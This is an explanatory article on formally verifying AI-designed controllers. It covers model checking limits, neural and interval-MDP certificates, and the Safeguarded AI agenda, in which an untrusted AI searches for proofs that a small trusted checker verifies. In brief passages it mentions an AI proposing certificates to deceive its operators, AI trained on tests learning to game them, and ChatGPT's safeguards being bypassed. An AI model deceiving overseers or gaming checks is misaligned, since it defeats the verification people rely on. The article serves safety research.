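# Formal verification of AI-designed controllers: the limits of model checking and the search for proof certificates

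## What does it mean to prove an AI-designed controller safe?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, rather than testing alone, to establish that a system behaves as its designers require. Engineers have used it on processor designs, aircraft software and operating-system kernels. Some people now want to use it on AI-designed controllers, such as a neural network that has learned by trial and error to steer a vehicle, or a program written by a language model to balance a power grid. Nobody can tell from a network's weights why it acts as it does, and tests cover only the situations somebody thought to try, whereas a proof covers every situation that a mathematical model of the surroundings allows.

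It is not yet known whether anyone can find such proofs for systems of realistic size. The standard automatic method, model checking, works through the states of the model, and there are soon too many for any computer to handle. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by "davidad", has proposed instead that a powerful AI system search for a proof, which a small and simple program would then check so that nobody has to take it on trust.

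### The terms, in a water tank

A *controller*, or policy, is a function from the observed state of a system to an action. For example, a controller for a water tank might take the water depth h in centimetres as input, open the inlet for the next minute if h is below 50, and otherwise keep it shut. This controller can be written in one line of code, but a neural network with a million weights that takes h as input and outputs "open" or "shut" is also a controller.

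A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the state changes under the controller's actions. In the tank, an open inlet adds 10 centimetres a minute, while the households downstream draw off d centimetres, where d can be anything from 0 to 10. The model includes the range of d but no probabilities within it. This is called Knightian uncertainty, where the possibilities are known but their odds are not. Other world models include probabilities, and many have both kinds of uncertainty.

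Substituting the controller into the world model gives the *closed loop*, a model with no control input left to choose. The depth a minute later, h⁺, is h + 10 − d when h is below 50 and h − d otherwise.

A *specification* is a formal statement of acceptable behaviour over time. For the tank, the specification is that the depth, starting from 50, never reaches 0 (dry) or 100 (overflow). When chance plays a part, the specification usually limits the probability of a violation instead.

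*Model checking* computes whether a model satisfies the specification by going through the model's states, one at a time or in large symbolic batches. Rounding all depths and demands to whole centimetres makes the tank easy to check. Starting from 50, the depth can be anywhere from 40 to 50 after one minute and anywhere from 40 to 59 after two. A third minute adds no new depths, so these twenty are all the tank can ever reach, and neither 0 nor 100 is among them.

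A *proof certificate* is an object that a checker can use to confirm that the specification holds. For the tank, the band of depths from 40 up to (but not including) 60 can serve as the certificate. The checker must confirm that the starting depth lies in the band, that no single step leads out of it, and that it contains neither 0 nor 100. Only the condition about steps needs an argument. Below 50 the water cannot fall and rises by at most 10, and from 50 upwards it cannot rise and falls by at most 10, so it stays in the band in both cases. This argument also holds for fractions of a centimetre, which the list of twenty depths left out, and for every pattern of demand over any length of time.

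A method is *sound* if everything it reports as proved is true of the model. Simulating a thousand random days and declaring the tank safe because none of them produced an overflow is an unsound method. A sound method may fail to reach an answer, or may reach a weak one. If the true chance of overflow is one in a million, a sound method could report the loose bound "at most one in a hundred", but not "at most one in a billion", which is false. A sound proof also covers only what is in the model, so if the inlet valve can jam open and the model leaves this out, the real tank can still overflow.

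### Hard to find, cheap to check

Finding the right band takes some thought even for a tank, and may take an enormous search for a trained network that steers a vehicle. Checking a proposed band is easier, and took only two sentences for the tank. Similarly, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 is tedious by hand, but confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 is quick.

An untrusted finder is acceptable because it cannot get a false certificate past a correct checker. Suppose an AI system proposes the band from 45 to 60 for the tank. The checker tries a depth of 50 with a demand of 10 and gets 40, which is outside the band. It rejects the proposal whether the AI made a mistake or was trying to deceive its operators. A bad finder can still waste computing time or fail to find a certificate.

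Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, borrowed the idea of a certifying algorithm so that black-box AI could do the hard searching without any loss of confidence in the result. A certifying algorithm outputs, along with its answer, enough extra information for a second algorithm to check the answer, and the second algorithm is simple enough for people to understand and verify by hand. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, compare the search to looking for a needle in a haystack, which is far harder than recognising a needle, and they put the size of a checker at a few hundred lines of human-written code.

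Checking a proof certificate is simple when the certificate is a formal derivation, because every line follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule and the checker only has to match patterns. When the certificate is itself a neural network, the checker must establish that an inequality holds over a whole continuous region of states, which takes more machinery and much more computing time. At best, checking then takes little computation compared with finding the certificate, and the size of the difference has to be measured.

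Dalrymple also saw an advantage in using proofs for training. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he contrasted code that passes tests with code that carries a proof accepted by a trusted kernel, the small core program of a proof checker. An AI system rewarded for passing tests can learn to satisfy only those tests. The kernel is much harder to game because the proof has to cover all cases.

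Anyone relying on the proof must still trust the checker, the world model and the specification, and assume that the deployed controller is the one the proof is about. If the specification leaves out a kind of harm, even a perfect checker will accept a valid proof for a controller that causes it.

### A running example

The tank has no probabilities, and most of the difficulties with certificates come in with chance. The smallest useful example has one number for its state. Imagine a drone flying down a corridor, with x as its distance in metres from the centre line (negative to the left, positive to the right):

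- World model: x⁺ = x + u + w, where u is the controller's correction and w is a gust of wind. Each w is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1.
- Controller: u = −0.5x, so at every step the drone corrects half of its error.
- Closed loop: x⁺ = 0.5x + w.
- Start: x = 0.
- Unsafe states: |x| ≥ 2, where the walls are.
- Horizon: 100 steps.

The task is to prove an upper bound on the probability that the drone touches a wall during the 100 steps. A certificate like the tank's band cannot work here because the gusts follow a normal distribution, which has no largest value. A gust strong enough to push the drone into a wall is always possible, though extremely unlikely.

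### The objection of 2023

In 2023 Dalrymple listed thirteen well-known problems in AI safety and briefly explained how his proposal, which he was renaming from the Open Agency Architecture to Safeguarded AI, would deal with each. One problem was that an AI system may behave well wherever its developers tested it and pursue the wrong goal elsewhere. Dalrymple replied that only an argument about *all* states can rule this out, and that formal methods with checkable certificates can supply such arguments. Another problem was that a very capable AI's plans may be too complicated for people to follow. He wanted people to check the concepts in the model and the specification, which should be far simpler than the plan, and to leave the plan itself to a formal proof. AI could speed up the search for that proof, as long as someone had formally verified the proof checker.

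A commenter did not believe that the model checking was feasible, even in principle, because a realistic world model would have far too many states and actions. The commenter had in mind tools such as COOL-MC, which queries a neural controller state by state, assembles the answers into a Markov chain (a model in which fixed probabilities lead from each state to the next) and runs a model checker on the chain. One could stop the procedure when the budget ran out, but some combinations of state and action would be missing from the chain. One could also group many states together, but the guarantee would then depend on how accurately the groups represented the original states.

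Dalrymple agreed that verifying real systems requires coarse-graining, that an AI would probably learn most of it, and that computing time trades off against the tightness of the bound. But he disputed that the result must therefore be dangerously imprecise. A finite computation can produce a probability bound that is sound for a model with uncountably many states, for instance by using interval MDPs, which are finite models whose transition probabilities are known only to within a range. The bound may be too loose to justify confidence in the controller, but then the controller never goes into service and the project fails harmlessly.

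He then conceded that he did not expect existing model-checking methods to scale well. He thought powerful AI heuristics would be needed in the search for a certificate, and that the certificate might need several kinds of argument step, whereas model checking relies on one big coarse-graining. All of this depended on a way of building world models out of parts, which he considered the really hard problem.

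The reply is convincing on soundness but leaves open whether the bounds would be useful. "The probability of failure is at most 100%" is a sound bound for any controller, and it requires no computation. The commenter could still worry about whether anyone can get bounds tight enough to act on, for models large enough to matter, with the resources available. When someone else pointed out that parts of the mathematics were unfinished, Dalrymple agreed, described the plan as more a research agenda than an engineering one, and put the chance of it all working in time at about 30%.

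The plan in the same discussion was to verify a particular controller, not the superintelligent AI that searches for it. The controller is a much smaller policy network, and the only acceptable argument from the AI would be that this network satisfies the specification when combined with the world model. This makes the task smaller than it may sound, but it doesn't shrink the world model, which Dalrymple said was to cover "an Earth-like situation".

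### Guaranteed Safe AI

A 2024 position paper by Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, turned this picture into a general framework. It defines a Guaranteed Safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of overestimating these effects. The definition applies regardless of how the AI system was created or how opaque it is.

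The paper grades verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, and automated tools that search for inputs on which the system fails are at levels 4 and 5. At level 6, the method would eventually cover every case if it ran forever. Level 8 adds a formula for how much a finite run leaves uncovered. Level 9, where certificates for controllers belong, gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read. The paper counts only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees, and it treats level 9 as sufficient for formal proofs because people then need to understand the checker but not the proof.

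They argue against relying on tests because a clean result shows only that the testers found no problems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

One objection is that the world may be too complicated for any model to be accurate enough. The authors have several answers, one of which is to put the uncertainty into the model and accept a weaker guarantee. If a controller provably meets its specification for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the controller should meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 100 steps, an ε of one in a thousand gives about 90%, and reaching 99% requires an ε of about one in ten thousand. Modest doubts about the model can therefore outweigh a very small proven failure probability. For human behaviour, the authors suggest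 specifying a set of possible behaviours and making the proof hold for each of them, as was done for household demand in the tank model.

Another answer, which seems weaker, is that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible. Such a system would show that an accurate model exists in some form, perhaps spread across billions of weights, but the framework needs one that people can audit. The authors acknowledge that interpretability and accuracy may conflict when a model has to include people. Their stronger argument is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and with a world model those assumptions are at least written down.

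### ARIA's programme, and what changed in 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body where Dalrymple became a programme director, funded the idea. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's budget as £59m. In the original thesis, Dalrymple described a "gatekeeper" approach in which frontier AI models would help experts write the world model and the specification, drive the search for proof certificates, and train controllers that are easy to verify. His example of a specification sets an upper bound on the probability that an AI controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. The machine-learning part of the programme was to produce, in simulation, a learned controller for a complex and important system, with proven probability bounds and better performance than uncertified rivals.

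ARIA cancelled that part in late 2025, shortly before applications for the main award closed. Dalrymple said in the ARIA interview that each new frontier model of the past year had exceeded his expectations, and that he now expected many of the capabilities he had planned to fund to arrive anyway. ARIA also dropped a planned second call for applications in physical systems, though existing projects were to run to completion. Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director.

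In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann moved the £18m intended for fine-tuning AI models to tooling, which covers languages for models, specifications and certificates, and infrastructure for large numbers of AI agents to work on them. Ammann judged a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before and turned the programme towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. In HACMS, an earlier programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, formally verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (a minimal operating-system core) withstood sustained attack by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The effort of writing such proofs has historically grown out of proportion to the size of the system, but Ammann expects AI to change this. ARIA has since put £22m into eight cybersecurity projects, and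 the open call on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page requires machine-checked proofs of key security properties, with a separate team attacking each verified system.

The change should help with verifying controllers, because better tools and provers help with any kind of proof. But success with secure software would be weak evidence that the same methods work for drones or power grids, because a program's text determines most of what it will do, while verifying a controller also requires an accurate model of its surroundings. The demonstration that would have tested the 2023 proposal most directly, a certified learned controller outperforming uncertified ones on a large problem, lost its dedicated funding.

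The revised thesis keeps the proposal's central bet. Ammann argues that systems with neural controllers have state spaces too large, and dynamics too entangled, for techniques designed for discrete, hand-written programs. A closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach. She therefore favours neural certificates, which are compact learned objects whose existence implies the desired property. A small trusted program can check them with far less effort than it takes to find them. She models them on the Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every path of a system and so proves that the system settles down. Control engineers have written such functions by hand for generations, and Ammann claims that training one can be tractable even when writing one by hand is hopeless.

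## Why does model checking fail on large models?

To prove a safety property, a basic model checker finds every state the model can reach and confirms that none of them is unsafe. It keeps a set of all the states found so far, and a waiting list of states whose successors it has yet to compute:

1. Put the starting states in the set and on the list.
2. Take a state off the list and compute every state that can follow it in one step.
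3. If one of these is unsafe, stop and report the path that led to it (a counterexample).
4. Otherwise, add any new states to the set and the list, and go back to step 2.
5. When the list is empty, the property is proved.

The search always ends because a finite model eventually runs out of new states. Until then, the checker has to keep every state it has found in memory. Otherwise, it could not distinguish new states from old ones and might revisit the same states forever.

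When chance plays a part, the checker needs a number for every state. Imagine a crude drone model with three states: centre, off-centre and wall. From the centre, the drone stays put with probability 0.9 and drifts off-centre with probability 0.1. From off-centre, it returns to the centre with probability 0.8, stays off-centre with probability 0.1 and hits the wall with probability 0.1. Let pₖ(s) be the probability of hitting the wall within k steps from state s. Then p₀ is 1 at the wall and 0 elsewhere, and each further round uses the one before:

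pₖ₊₁(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · pₖ(s′)

Here P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′, and the sum runs over all states s′. For a drone starting at the centre, the probability is 0 after one step, 0.01 after two and 0.02 after three. After a hundred rounds it is about 0.63.

This procedure is called *value iteration*. If the model allows several possibilities without giving their probabilities, such as a calm or a windy day, the checker computes the sum for each one and keeps the largest, so the result covers the worst case. The checker must store a probability for every state, and usually all the transition probabilities, until the last round.

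### State explosion

A model with n yes/no variables has 2ⁿ possible states. Ten variables give 1,024 states, 30 give about a billion, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

A checker that uses one bit of memory per possible state, to record whether it has found that state, needs 134 megabytes for 30 Boolean variables, 137 gigabytes for 40 and 141 terabytes for 50. Value iteration typically uses 64 bits per state for the probabilities alone. A computer with a thousand times more memory can handle only about ten more variables.

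Combining parts also multiplies the number of states in a model. A machine with ten states is easy to check, but ten such machines running side by side have ten billion joint states. Bošnački and Wijs (2018), in *Model checking*, call limited scalability the method's main drawback, and researchers have spent decades trying to reduce the computation it requires.

### How far COOL-MC got

COOL-MC (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), the tool the commenter had in mind in 2023, applies exhaustive search to trained neural controllers. It connects a standard toolkit for training controllers to Storm, a model checker for systems that involve chance. The user supplies a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of the world that leaves the choice of action open in every state. COOL-MC builds a Markov chain outwards from the starting state, running the network on each new state to choose the action,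 and Storm then checks the chain.

COOL-MC needs only the network's outputs, so it works for any architecture. It also leaves out every state the controller never visits. In a taxi simulation, this reduced the number of states from 8,576 to 252.

The hardest test was a grid on which the controller had to avoid two obstacles. On a 10 × 10 grid, the full model had about 1.1 million states and 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory. Fixing the controller's actions removed three quarters of the transitions, and Storm could then compute the expected time until a collision. Gross and colleagues ran all of this on a laptop with 8 GB of memory:

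| Grid | States in the chain | Transitions | Time to build | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 1,000,000 | 29,256,683 | 3,106 s | 226 s |
| 11 × 11 | 1,771,561 | 52,433,826 | 3,909 s | 314 s |
| 12 × 12 | 2,985,984 | 89,198,366 | 6,619 s | failed |

The laptop's memory limited the chain's size, but building the chain took most of the time. The number of states equals the grid's width to the sixth power, as one would expect if three objects with two coordinates each can be anywhere. A 100 × 100 grid would therefore have 10¹² states. COOL-MC built the two larger chains at about 450 states a second, and at that rate the chain for a 100 × 100 grid would take 70 years. Running the network on many machines at once would help, but adding a third obstacle would multiply the number of states by 10,000.

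Controllers that choose their actions at random are even harder to check, because the checker must follow every action that has a positive probability. In one example from *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024), building and checking a chain of 15,625 states took 1,325 seconds with such a controller. Storm took 2 seconds for a model with the same number of states and no neural network. Checking took a negligible part of the time in both cases, so nearly all the extra time went into building the chain with the network.

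More recent applications have also been small. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) uses a model of intensive care that Storm could have checked directly, and warns that exhaustive analysis becomes intractable for larger models. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists chains of at most 27,856 states for a controller that schedules maintenance on a network of bridges.

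A checker that runs out of budget before exploring every state can still give a sound upper bound on the probability of failure if it counts every unexplored state as a failure. The bound will be tight if the controller rarely leaves the explored part, but loose if the probability is spread thinly over a huge number of states. Klauck's dissertation on "deep statistical model checking" instead simulates many runs without storing the state space. This works on much larger models, but it produces a statistical estimate instead of a proof.

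### Describing states instead of listing them

COOL-MC failed at three million states, but engineers verify circuits with hundreds of one-bit registers, which have far more possible states than any computer could list. They can do this because a checker can describe a set of states without listing each one.

For example, 300 yes/no variables have 2²⁹⁹ states in which an even number of variables are "yes". To decide whether a state belongs to this set, one can go through its variables in order and only keep track of whether the number of "yes" values so far is even or odd. A *binary decision diagram* stores a set in this way, as a flowchart that tests one variable at a time and merges branches that continue identically. For this set, it needs 599 nodes. A symbolic model checker runs the usual search on such diagrams, computing the successors of a whole set of states at once. *Model-checking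 ecological state-transition graphs* uses a related kind of diagram to ease the state explosion in its ecosystem models.

The diagram is small only if the set has a pattern that the order of the tests exposes. A diagram recording that two 32-bit numbers are equal needs 96 nodes if it compares them bit by bit, but about 13 billion if it tests every bit of the first number before any of the second. For the product of two numbers, the diagram grows exponentially with the number of bits in any order, which is a problem for world models whose equations multiply one variable by another.

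Hardware engineers now mostly rely on solvers for logical formulas. The leading algorithm, IC3 (also called property-directed reachability, or PDR), searches for an *inductive invariant* instead of computing the exact set of reachable states. An inductive invariant is a condition that holds at the start, still holds after every step, and excludes all unsafe states. The band of depths from 40 to 60 in the water tank is an example.

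*IC3-Evolve* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how IC3 searches for an invariant. IC3 maintains a series of formulas F₀, F₁, …, Fₖ. F₀ describes the starting states, and each Fᵢ describes a set that includes every state reachable within i steps, usually along with many that are not. A SAT solver (a program that finds values making a logical formula true, or proves that none exist) searches the last set for a state that can reach an unsafe state in one step. If it finds one, it looks for a predecessor in the previous set, and continues backwards in the same way. If the path goes back to a starting state, it is a real counterexample. If a state has no predecessor in the previous set, IC3 adds a *lemma*, a condition that excludes this state and as many others as possible. When two neighbouring formulas describe the same set, no step leads out of it, so the set is the invariant.

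Success depends on finding good lemmas. *Agentic-IC3* (Fan, Cho et al., 2026) gives an example with two copies of a small circuit that must always finish at the same moment. Each copy has 11 bits of memory, so the pair has about four million possible states. To exclude one bad state, a conventional checker produced the lemma that a certain bit in the first copy is 0. This is true after one step but false later, so it doesn't help the final proof. A better lemma is that both copies are always in the same phase. Together with two more equalities, for the counters and the "finished" signals, it proves the property for all four million states.

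A third technique, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, starts with a coarse model that merges many states into one. If the coarse model is safe, so is the original, because merging only adds possible behaviour. If the checker finds a counterexample, it tests whether the same failure can happen in the original model. If it can, the fault is real. Otherwise, the checker uses the counterexample to choose which merged states to split, then tries again. This works well when safety depends on only a few details of the system. Designers can also train a controller on the merged states, so that it takes the same action throughout each one, and retrain it on finer states if verification fails.

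All these methods can still fail on hardware designs. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) notes that checking even a small circuit module can take days or never finish, so engineers often check only a limited number of steps, with no guarantee about what happens after that.

### AI inside the model checker

Good guesses can help IC3, and a bad guess wastes time but cannot make a false proof pass. Fan and colleagues let a language model read the circuit's source code and propose lemmas, and a solver checks each one before IC3 uses it. Their system solved 10 of 14 benchmark problems within an hour each, including four that all three of the other checkers they tried failed to solve. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a language model that can read the design finds relationships that are hard to see in individual bits.

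Smaller learned components can help too. *A-IC3* (Zhou and Hu, 2026) trains a lightweight program to choose, during the proof, among existing strategies for generalising lemmas. *LeGend* (2026) uses learning to generate the lemmas themselves, and reports substantial speed-ups with negligible overhead.

Miao and colleagues use a language model beforehand to rewrite parts of the checker's code. They accept a rewrite only if every "safe" verdict on the test problems comes with an invariant that a separate program confirms, and every "unsafe" verdict with a counterexample that works when replayed. Passing these tests doesn't prove that the new code is correct on other problems, but users can have each new invariant checked in the same way. So at least in hardware, model checking can already combine untrusted search with a trusted check. However, Miao and colleagues observe that the strongest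 entries in recent hardware model-checking competitions are still mostly conventional.

Learning can also speed up the search for errors. In an experiment in POSTECH's *RL-based Heuristics Learning for Model Checking*, a search that used a learned order found a deadlock in under a second, while one that visited states in order of distance from the start took over nine minutes. This is useful for debugging, but a proof of safety still has to account for all the states that the faster search skipped.

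Ghalya Alwhishi and colleagues published a learned model checker in an IEEE journal in 2026. It handles models with more than 10¹¹⁹² reachable states and takes about 2 milliseconds per formula, according to *Forty Years, a Mountain of Failed Shortcuts*, a summary on the website AIb2.io. The models are Kripke structures, graphs of states labelled with the basic facts that hold in each, and they have no transition probabilities.

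The number of states is less impressive than it looks, because a model can have many states and still be easy to check. Four thousand light switches that anyone can flip at any time have over 10¹²⁰⁰ joint states, but proving that each switch is always either on or off takes one line. More importantly, the learned checker replaces the usual search with a trained network's prediction. Its answers matched those of conventional checkers on the tested cases, but this doesn't prove that they are right on others. Conventional checkers can confirm its answers only on models they could already handle, so nobody knows whether its answers are right on the rest. A learned checker of this kind can't replace a proof, but it could suggest where to look for one.

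### Losing the structure

Circuits suit these methods because their states consist of bits and their designers built them around simple relationships, such as two counters staying equal. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, explains that most model-checking tools were made for finite or countable sets of states. They generally cannot be applied unmodified to systems that combine continuous states, chance and non-linear dynamics.

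When states are continuous, the checker usually has to divide the state space into cells first, and each added dimension multiplies the number of cells. The division also turns a simple curve into a ragged set of cells that is much harder to describe briefly.

Chance makes symbolic methods less effective. Decision diagrams save space by merging states that have the same answer, which is easier for a yes/no property because there are only two answers. In the drone's corridor, gusts can carry the drone from any position to any other in one step, so every position is reachable and a yes/no search doesn't provide useful information. The verifier must instead compute the probability of touching a wall, which changes continuously with distance from the centre line, so few states can be merged. Standard IC3 doesn't help either, because it proves that an event can never happen, and the drone can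 always touch a wall.

A neural controller has no readable design. COOL-MC runs the network on every state because it has no rule for predicting the action in one state from the action in another. A solver can be given the whole network as a formula, but the formula may have millions of terms and no source code to explain them. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) proved in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* that no algorithm can settle every reachability question for such controllers when the environment is unpredictable.

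The commenter was therefore right to doubt that methods like COOL-MC would scale, but the number of states is a poor measure of the difficulty. Four thousand switches are easy to check, while a 12 × 12 grid with a neural controller was too much for a laptop. A neural controller's behavior can also follow a pattern. The drone in the running example halves its error at every step, and a network trained for the same job might behave similarly. The expression 0.5x describes this behavior at every position in the corridor, but a Markov chain built state by state records it only as a long list of separate transitions.

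## Can a continuous world be reduced to a finite model without losing the guarantee?

Dividing the drone's corridor into cells gives a finite model with one state per cell. But the drone behaves slightly differently at different positions in the same cell, so a property proved for a model that ignores these differences is not guaranteed to hold for the original continuous system.

For each pair of cells, an *interval MDP* gives a lower and an upper limit on the probability of moving from the first cell to the second in one step. This probability can differ between positions in the first cell, so the limits must hold for every position there.

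### From cells to intervals

Take cells 0.1 metres wide, and suppose the drone is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.5. The controller halves the error, so the average next position is between 0.2 and 0.25, and the gusts spread the drone around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the average is 0.2, the drone lands between 0.2 and 0.3 with probability 0.341. If it is 0.25, the probability is 0.383, and anything in between gives a probability in between. The same calculation works for the neighbouring cells:

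| Next cell | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.1 | 0.061 | 0.136 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.242 | 0.341 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.341 | 0.383 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.136 | 0.242 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.021 | 0.061 |

This is easy because the drone's equation is simple. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) describes a method that also works for non-linear systems. It divides the possible disturbances into pieces of known probability. For each piece, it computes a region that contains every state the system could reach from the starting cell. The lower limit for a target cell is the total probability of the pieces whose regions lie entirely inside it. The upper limit is the total for the pieces whose regions touch it. If a region is larger than necessary, the interval becomes wider but remains correct. With a neural controller, the region must also allow for every action the network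 might take within the cell.

A cell that is partly unsafe counts as entirely unsafe, and so does everything outside the grid.

### Assuming the worst at every step

The checker then runs value iteration, as it would for any finite model, but for each cell it uses the combination of allowed probabilities that makes failure most likely. To find this combination, it first assigns every next cell its lower limit. For the drone between 0.4 and 0.5, these limits add up to about 0.81. The checker then assigns the remaining 0.19 to the most dangerous cells first, which here are those farthest from the centre line, filling each up to its upper limit.

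The result is an upper bound for the original system with its infinitely many positions. Let pₖ(x) be the true probability of failure within k steps from the exact position x, and let Vₖ(c) be the number computed for cell c. With no steps left, both are 1 for unsafe states and 0 for safe ones. Now suppose that Vₖ is at least as large as pₖ everywhere. For any position x in cell c,

pₖ₊₁(x) ≤ Σ P(x, c′) · Vₖ(c′) ≤ Vₖ₊₁(c)

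where P(x, c′) is the true probability of landing in cell c′ from x, and the sum runs over all cells. The first inequality holds because the true probability is an average of pₖ over the possible landing positions, and replacing pₖ with the larger Vₖ can only raise it. The second holds because the true landing probabilities are within the intervals, so they are among the combinations from which the checker took the worst. The bound therefore holds after one more step, and by repetition after any number of steps.

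So Dalrymple was right about soundness in 2023. Choosing the cells badly cannot make the bound false, but it can make it useless.

### What a loose bound does

The interval model allows behavior that the real drone cannot produce. In the worst case, it effectively moves the drone to the outer edge of its cell after every step, and wider cells make this error larger.

With the walls 2 metres away, the drone is so safe that even a few cells give a bound far below one in a billion. A stricter specification shows the effect better. Suppose the drone must stay within half a metre of the centre line for 100 steps. The true probability of failure is about 0.15%. The interval method gives these upper bounds:

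| Cells | Width of each | Proven bound on failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 m | 46% |
| 4 | 0.25 m | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1 m | 0.8% |

If the operators accept a failure probability of at most 1%, they will refuse this controller when they use one or four cells and accept it when they use ten, although the controller is the same each time. No grid can give a bound below the true failure probability, which is 0.15% here, so a controller that fails 2% of the time can never pass. A loose bound therefore leads to the harmless failure that Dalrymple described, as long as people respect the refusal. But if a method refuses nearly every good controller, people will be tempted to deploy one without a proof.

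In theory, smaller cells can make the bound as tight as one likes. *Robustly Complete Finite-State Abstractions for Control Synthesis of Stochastic Systems* (2023) shows this by comparison with slightly disturbed versions of the system. However small the disturbance, there is an interval model whose range of probabilities includes the system's true probability and stays within the range for the disturbed versions. Whether this is practical depends on how many cells the model needs.

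### The price in cells

The corridor from −2 to 2 needs 40 cells of width 0.1. A system with six such variables needs 40⁶ cells, or about 4.1 billion. Storing one number per cell would take 33 gigabytes, which is manageable, but storing two limits for each of the 1.7 × 10¹⁹ pairs of cells would take about 270 million terabytes. Halving the cell width to get a tighter bound doubles the number of cells in one dimension and multiplies it by 64 in six dimensions.

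Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, published results from a friendly competition in which developers run their tools on shared problems. One of the tools, IntervalMDP.jl, builds interval models and searches for a good controller at the same time, choosing from a short list of actions in each cell. It ran on a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory. The last column gives the proven lower and upper bounds on the probability that the resulting controller meets its specification, averaged over the starting cells:

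| System | Variables | Cells | Time | Memory | Proven success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol robot | 2 | 441 | 4 s | 37 MB | 99.99–100% |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 2,500 | 21 s | 39 MB | 29–93% |
| Anaesthesia | 3 | 4,800 | 0.8 s | 13 MB | 34–100% |
| Building | 4 | 1,225 | 0.1 s | 2 MB | 6–31% |
| Car | 7 | 157,500 | 30 h | 3 GB | at least 0% |
| Building | 7 | 4,915,200 | 1.8 h | 781 MB | 0–100% |

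The times cover building the model and computing the lower bound. The patrol robot's result is excellent, but both seven-variable results are worthless as guarantees. After 30 hours, the tool had proved only that the car would reach its target with a probability of at least zero. None of the cells lay entirely inside the target, so the tool could not guarantee that the car would arrive. For the larger building, a model with nearly five million cells gave a lower bound of less than one in ten billion.

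Some results were better than the averages suggest. For anaesthesia, the lower bound from the best starting cell was 99.98%. The grid is also not always the cause of a low number. In the smaller building, even the upper bound averaged only 31%, so either the tool found a poor controller or the task was too hard with the four heating levels available.

Designing a controller takes more memory than verifying one. Another tool, IMPaCT, needed 7.4 GB to store the transitions of a three-variable car model with only 7,938 cells, because it stored them for each of 30 actions. Verifying a finished controller requires one set of transitions, though the intervals are wider if the controller's action varies within a cell. This reduces memory by a factor of 30 at most, and adding one more variable with 40 cells would more than cancel the saving.

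### Making the model cheaper

Exploiting structure in the system saves the most memory. If an independent gust acts on each of the six variables, the probability of landing in a six-dimensional cell is the product of six one-dimensional probabilities. The checker can then store 6 × 40 intervals per starting cell instead of 4.1 billion, which reduces the 270 million terabytes to about 16. IntervalMDP.jl uses this idea, which is how it fitted the transitions between five million cells into 781 MB. AMYTISS, also in the competition, can recompute transitions as needed instead of storing them, which saves memory but takes more time.

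These techniques shrink the list of transitions but not the number of cells, while SySCoRe reduces the number of variables. It replaced the seven-variable building model with a two-variable one and computed how far their behavior could differ. It then divided the smaller model into nine million cells, a much finer grid than would be feasible in seven dimensions. In 71 seconds, using 5.3 GB of memory, it found a controller that keeps one room within half a degree of 20°C for six steps. The proven probability of success reached about 97% from the best starting states.

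On nearly the same task, IntervalMDP.jl had produced a bound of practically zero. The comparison is inexact because Abate and colleagues note some confusion about the building's equations across the tools, but the difference is so large that finding the right two variables must have mattered more than computing power. Two variables are enough for this seven-variable building because the specification depends on only one temperature, which the rest of the building affects in a simple way. A system where many variables interact may not allow such a reduction.

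An uneven grid can also help. The checker starts with large cells and splits only those that contribute most to the gap between the upper and lower bounds. *Abstraction-based Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020) uses the specification to choose which cells to split and stops when the controller is provably close enough to the best possible. *StocHy* (2019) combines stepwise refinement with sparse matrices, which store only the non-zero transitions, and its developers verified models with up to 12 continuous variables. An even grid with ten cells per variable would have a trillion cells in 12 dimensions. Such a result therefore depends on large cells being good enough in most places, and we can't judge how hard the problem was from the number of variables alone.

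The checker can also prove more with the same cells. Gracia and Lahijanian give an example in which the disturbance falls into one of five pieces, each with probability 1/5. Whichever piece it is, the system could land in more than one cell, so the lower limit on each cell's probability is zero. One of the five pieces always takes the system to one of two particular cells, so the two together must have a probability of at least 1/5. But the intervals allow both to have probability zero at once, and the checker must therefore guard against a case that cannot happen.

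One method stores the probability of reaching a group of cells and assumes the worst only about where in the group the system lands. For any given division of the states and disturbances, this is provably at least as tight as using intervals, and it needs no linear programming. In experiments, the method also achieved a favourable balance between tightness, memory and time.

### The paper Dalrymple cited

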